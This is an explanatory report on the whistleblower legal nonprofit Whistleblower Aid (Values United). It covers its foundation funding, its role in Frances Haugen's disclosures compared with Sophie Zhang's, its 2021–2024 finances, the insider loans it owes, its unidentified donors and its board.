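Democracy Fund Voice made its grant more than a year before Haugen contacted Tye, and Democracy Fund's first grant began several months before she did, so neither funder can have made these grants with her case in mind. Democracy Fund filed its first grant under "Oversight and Accountability" and the later ones under "Preventing Authoritarian Abuse of Power", although it also has headings for digital democracy and for civil rights online. Its main interest in Whistleblower Aid seems to have been government conduct.

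Democracy Fund's December 2020 grant ran until November 2022, a period that covers Haugen's first contact with Tye, her disclosures and the year after them. The grant was general operating support, so Whistleblower Aid could use it for her case without asking permission. Democracy Fund made the grant before Haugen contacted Tye, so it did not choose her, but some of its money may still have paid for her lawyers.

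Omidyar Network was already interested in technology whistleblowers before Haugen came forward. On 9 February 2021 it held an online session on the subject, recorded in its slides, *The Tech We Want* (2021). The main speaker was Ifeoma Ozoma, a former policy employee of Google, Facebook and Pinterest who had exposed discrimination at work. The session covered plans for guides on finding a lawyer, dealing with reporters and keeping information secure. It also covered plans for relief funds for workers who had lost their jobs, though Omidyar Network was still working out the details. In the slides, Omidyar Network wrote that the change it wanted would come from "workers stepping into their power" and not from executives.

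This supports part of Greenwald's argument. Omidyar Network wanted employees to challenge technology companies and was preparing to help them weeks or months before Haugen found a lawyer. However, the plans were for general resources, and the slides do not mention Whistleblower Aid. The slides also recommend that anyone funding such resources state all contributions clearly, which would have spared Haugen's supporters some of the later suspicion.

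Democracy Fund increased its support for Whistleblower Aid after Haugen's disclosures, from an average of $150,000 a year to $200,000. It may have approved of the group's work with Haugen, but the increase could also reflect inflation or Democracy Fund's growing concern about abuse of power in government.

### Haugen and Sophie Zhang

The case of Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data analyst, is the best available comparison for judging the effect of the backing. In April 2021 Julia Carrie Wong of The Guardian began publishing stories based on Zhang's documents. The stories described how Facebook had been slow to act against fake accounts that political leaders used in countries such as Honduras and Azerbaijan. Zhang had first raised the problem with managers up to a vice-president, and Facebook had fired her in 2020 for poor performance. Her disclosures got far less attention than Haugen's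 did that autumn.

Zhang said she had "zero PR preparation" and did everything herself, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *A tale of two Facebook leaks* (2021). Haugen had a publicist, lawyers and a planned sequence of releases. The Wall Street Journal first published eleven articles, 60 Minutes then introduced her to the public, and a group of eighteen news outlets later received access to the files. Wong thought this careful planning was a big part of why Haugen's revelations had such a strong impact.

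The two women differed in more than professional help. The article describes Haugen as white and at ease in public, and Zhang as a trans woman from a Chinese immigrant family who calls herself an introvert. Their subjects also differed, and Wong suspected that American senators and voters cared more about teenage girls on Instagram than about political manipulation abroad. Haugen's own disclosures support this suspicion. A Wall Street Journal story from the same files, about human trafficking and violence around the world, had the same publicity team behind it but drew a weaker response and did not lead to the congressional hearing.

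Professional publicity probably made Haugen's disclosures more prominent, and Omidyar-backed groups paid for some of it. Their money is much less likely to have led to the disclosures, because she was already offering Tye the documents when she first contacted him.

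## Finances, donors and board, 2021–2026

Whistleblower Aid had its best fundraising year in 2022, the first full year after Haugen's disclosures. Over the next two years it spent about $1.4 million more than it took in. ProPublica's summaries of its returns give these totals:

| Year | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses | Surplus or loss | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
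| 2021 | $2,193,407 | $2,194,006 | $2,294,363 | -$100,357 | -$1,145,407 |
| 2022 | $3,362,191 | $3,716,490 | $2,054,499 | $1,661,991 | $513,977 |
| 2023 | $1,204,984 | $1,256,759 | $1,893,540 | -$636,781 | -$122,804 |
| 2024 | $1,334,533 | $1,362,547 | $2,141,858 | -$779,311 | -$517,261 |

Over the four years, revenue exceeded expenses by $145,542, so the 2022 surplus slightly more than covered the other three years' losses.

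No figures for 2025 are public yet. Grantable's data, updated in September 2026, still ended with the 2024 return. This gap is normal, because the charity usually files late in the year and databases take time to add new returns. The Internal Revenue Service received each of the charity's returns for 2020 to 2023 in November of the following year.

### The 2022 surplus and the fall in 2023

Contributions rose by $1.17 million in 2022, while expenses fell by about $240,000. Most of the extra money probably came from a few large gifts rather than from small donors moved by publicity. Haugen had made the organisation well known, and Zatko's allegations against Twitter kept it in the news, but the crowdfunding page for Haugen herself had raised only $67,114. Cause IQ lists $1,130,750 from Fidelity Charitable, without a year. If that money arrived in 2022, it would account for nearly the whole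 increase, and for much of the later drop when nothing similar followed.

In 2023 contributions fell by $2.16 million, or 64%, to less than the charity had raised in 2019. Most of the drop must have been due to donors other than its regular foundations. Democracy Fund made a $200,000 grant in December of both 2022 and 2023, and the Endeavor Foundation, another regular donor, gave at most $200,000 less than before.

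Recording a promised grant in full at the start may have exaggerated both the rise and the fall, since it makes later years look poorer than they are. At the end of 2023, Values United was still owed $945,570, about half of its total assets, according to Siviq. Its services had earned only $404,860 by then, so more than half of what it was owed must have been something other than unpaid fees, most likely promised gifts. The amount owed was almost the same a year later, either because new promises had replaced the old ones or because payment was slow.

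Spending rose in 2024 mainly because the charity employed more people. Staff costs increased 49% to $1,209,429, and the return listed eight employees, compared with three in 2020. Whistleblower Aid was also doing more of its own fundraising. It paid outside fundraisers $43,500, down from $136,425 in 2021. Including staff time, fundraising still cost 19 cents for each dollar given.

### Did the charity earn a share of whistleblowers' awards?

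Values United had its first income from services in 2022, when it earned $353,085. This income fell to $51,775 in 2023 and $28,014 in 2024. In its 2024 return, the charity called it "earned legal fees".

These fees probably came at least partly from awards to clients. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects in some cases. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says in its directory that Whistleblower Aid charges no fees apart from a small percentage of such awards. The sharp drop after 2022 is also consistent with awards, which are large and irregular. But a settlement between a client and an employer could produce the same pattern, and the label on the 2024 income does not prove where the 2022 income came from. No public evidence links the money to a particular client.

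### How it operates with more debts than assets

A charity with negative net assets can keep operating as long as it has cash for its bills and its creditors are willing to wait. At the end of 2024, Values United had $769,454 in cash and owed $79,789 in ordinary bills. The cash would have covered almost five months of spending at that year's rate, excluding interest it was not paying.

Nearly all of Values United's $2,264,595 in liabilities was debt to insiders. It owed $915,605 in loans and $1,269,201 in interest, which the return lists as payable to "related parties". The loan balance is the same amount the charity owed Tye and his father at the end of 2020, so they are almost certainly still the lenders. Siviq's page mistakenly lists the loans as assets, but its total for assets correctly excludes them. Without this debt, the charity would have had net assets of about $1.67 million.

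The unpaid interest is now larger than the original loans. In 2024 it grew by $245,967, that year's entire interest charge, so the charity paid none of the charge in cash. The charge equalled 27% of the original loans but about 12.7% of the loans and unpaid interest combined, which suggests that the interest on the family's loans compounds. At that rate, the debt would have grown by about another $277,000 in 2025.

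It is harder to judge whether these terms are fair. Lending to a new charity with no assets was risky, and the charity says banks and foundations had refused. The lenders have also been patient. But Values United had $915,253 in cash at the start of 2024, and it reported no investment income in 2023 or 2024. Using some of that cash to repay the family would have saved a good deal of interest, but it would also have left less for salaries and cases while the charity was losing money. Tye has a personal interest in that choice, so the other directors should make it without him.

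### The correction in the 2024 accounts

The charity lost $779,311 in 2024, but its net assets fell by only $394,457 because it also recorded a prior-period adjustment of $384,854. This adjustment corrects earlier years' results, so the charity added it directly to net assets instead of counting it as new income.

Values United did not explain the correction in the notes to its return. Cancelled debts can hardly explain it, because the charity's debts rose that year by exactly the interest charge plus $24,057 in ordinary bills. More likely, the charity had left some income out of its earlier accounts. A possible clue is that the return's public support test lists 2024 contributions of $1,534,533, exactly $200,000 more than the main accounts. That is the usual size of a grant from Democracy Fund or the Endeavor Foundation, so the charity may have assigned one of these grants to different years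 in different parts of the return.

### Business with insiders

ProPublica marks every return from 2021 to 2024 as reporting transactions with insiders. For 2024 these were the loans, as Values United answered "no" to the questions about grants to insiders and about business dealings with directors, officers, their relatives or companies they controlled. Tye's earlier arrangement as its landlord had so either ended or become too small to report. The loans probably also explain the entries for 2021 to 2023, since the charity owed the same principal before and after those years.

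In its return, Whistleblower Aid does not classify its payments to Compass Rose, the law firm where Andrew Bakaj worked on the Ukraine case, as insider transactions. The firm, which still shared the charity's address, received $217,658 for legal services in 2024, more than any other contractor. Bakaj is now the charity's chief legal counsel, but he was not among the four employees who earned more than $100,000 that year. The charity may have been paying for his work through the firm, which would be a common arrangement for a lawyer with a private practice, but donors cannot tell from the return how much of the money was for him.

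### Donors outside the Omidyar group

Apart from Democracy Fund, four funders appear in grant records:

| Funder | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity Charitable | $1,130,750 | Year not given |
| Endeavor Foundation | About $501,000 to $802,000 | 2021–2023 |
| William and Flora Hewlett Foundation | $100,000 | June 2024 |
| Protect Democracy Project | $100,000 | No later than 2023 |

The Endeavor Foundation figure is a range because the grants database Granted lists two identical grants for 2021 and two more for 2022, and the second grant in each year may be a separate payment or a duplicate entry. Granted also lists a $100,000 grant from the foundation for 2020. All of these grants were for general operating support, as was the Hewlett grant, which ran for 12 months according to the Hewlett Foundation's record. Cause IQ is the source for the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that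 works against threats to American democracy.

Fidelity Charitable manages donor-advised funds, which are accounts where people set aside money for charity. Donors take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later, and they can remain anonymous to the public and even to the charity that gets the money. The $1,130,750 could have come from one wealthy person or from many account holders.

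Named foundations and nonprofits gave between 16% and 20% of the $8.1 million in contributions that Values United reported for 2021 to 2024. This counts Democracy Fund's three grants from December 2022 onwards and assumes that the Protect Democracy money arrived in those years. Adding the Fidelity money raises the share to between 30% and 34%, but the people behind it are unknown. At least two-thirds of the total therefore has no publicly identified source.

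Some of that money came from other large donors. In the public-support test for 2020 to 2024, private donors who each gave more than about $215,000 exceeded that threshold by a total of $2,634,176. Democracy Fund and the Endeavor Foundation account for at most $1.37 million of this excess. The remaining $1.26 million or more should have come from other individuals, companies or private foundations, because money from a public charity such as Fidelity Charitable does not normally count towards the excess. If Values United included the Fidelity money anyway, the unexplained amount could be as small as $350,000.

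Whistleblower Aid counted 75% of its support as public, down from 82% a year earlier. One-third is enough to pass the public support test. The percentage can make a charity's donors look more numerous than they are, because one rich person's gift through a donor-advised fund normally counts in full as public support.

Whistleblower Aid asks possible clients not to donate, but gives no reason on its donations page. The most likely reason is secrecy. A card payment or emailed receipt would link an employee to a whistleblowers' law firm, perhaps months before the employee reported anything, and an employer or leak investigator might find that record. The request also helps the organisation avoid any suggestion that a donation can buy representation.

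### The board

Whistleblower Aid listed six directors in June 2026. The offices and dates below come mainly from its tax returns.

| Director | Position on the board | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Lydia Bean | Chair in 2017, later president | Nonprofit leader and fellow at New America, a think tank |
| John Tye | Director since 2017, vice-president | Founder and former chief executive |
| Lauren Bartlett | Treasurer in 2019, secretary since 2020 | Law professor at Saint Louis University |
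| Simone Grimes | Treasurer since October 2020 | Chief financial officer |
| Miles Taylor | Director since November 2023 | Former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security |
| Joan Donovan | Joined in 2025 or 2026 | Disinformation researcher at Boston University |

Donovan's starting date is an estimate based on her absence from the 2024 return. Taylor is the only other director to have joined since 2020, so all the directors who oversaw the 2021 change of chief executive are still on the board.

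In 2024 Values United counted four of its five voting directors, all but Tye, as independent under the tax authorities' definition. That definition mainly concerns pay and financial dealings, and a founder can have influence that it does not measure. Bean has served with Tye since the charity began operating, and Bartlett since at least 2019. Tye has been a director, an employee and a creditor at the same time. The other four directors are unpaid and can outvote him, but the returns list each as working two hours a week for the charity, so they probably depend heavily on what Tye and the staff tell them.

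The 2024 return lists Tye's average working week as 4.5 hours and his earnings as $90,604, which would come to about $390 an hour. The 4.5 could be a misprint for 45, or some of the money could have been for earlier work.

Donovan was a client of Whistleblower Aid in her dispute with Harvard before she became a director. LittleSis, a database of connections between influential people and organisations, lists her both among the organisation's leaders and among the people it has served. Her experience as a client can be useful, because she knows what the service is like for the people who rely on it, and it does not in itself make her dependent. But if the organisation still represents her, she is helping to supervise her own lawyers, and she should stay out of decisions about her case and what to spend on it.

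Values United reports having a written conflict-of-interest policy. The charity keeps a list of people and interests that could create a conflict, and gives it to directors each year when they renew their commitment to the policy. Directors without a personal stake review pay using figures from comparable organisations and advice from an outside lawyer, and they keep minutes of their decisions. But the charity's 2024 return dates the last pay review to April 2021, the month Liu arrived. The board may have agreed to her later raises when it hired her, or the charity may have copied an old sentence into the new return. If neither is true, the raises did not go through the process the charity describes.

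Taylor brought political risk as well as experience. In 2018, while working in the first Trump administration, he wrote an anonymous newspaper article about officials resisting the president from within. President Trump issued a memorandum on 9 April 2025 ordering agencies to revoke Taylor's security clearance and review his conduct in government. The order also covered clearances held by people at organisations associated with Taylor. It named the University of Pennsylvania but not Whistleblower Aid, and there is no public sign that agencies applied it to the charity's staff. The threat was serious for an organisation that advises intelligence officers, since its lawyers may need clearances to discuss a client's evidence. Taylor was still a director more than a year later.

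### Audits and state registration

Values United again reported no independent audit of its 2024 accounts. An auditor would normally have examined the $384,854 correction and the interest on the family's loans, so donors have only the charity's own figures for both.

Many American states also require charities to register before they ask residents for money. Values United's 2020 return listed California, New York and the District of Columbia as places where it could solicit donations. A database entry from July 2025 lists it as delinquent in California, meaning that it had not filed required reports or paid fees. Delinquent charities are not supposed to raise money in the state until they fix the problem. The label often reflects late paperwork rather than misconduct, and it does not affect a charity's federal tax exemption. It is unconfirmed whether Values United has since returned to good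 standing.
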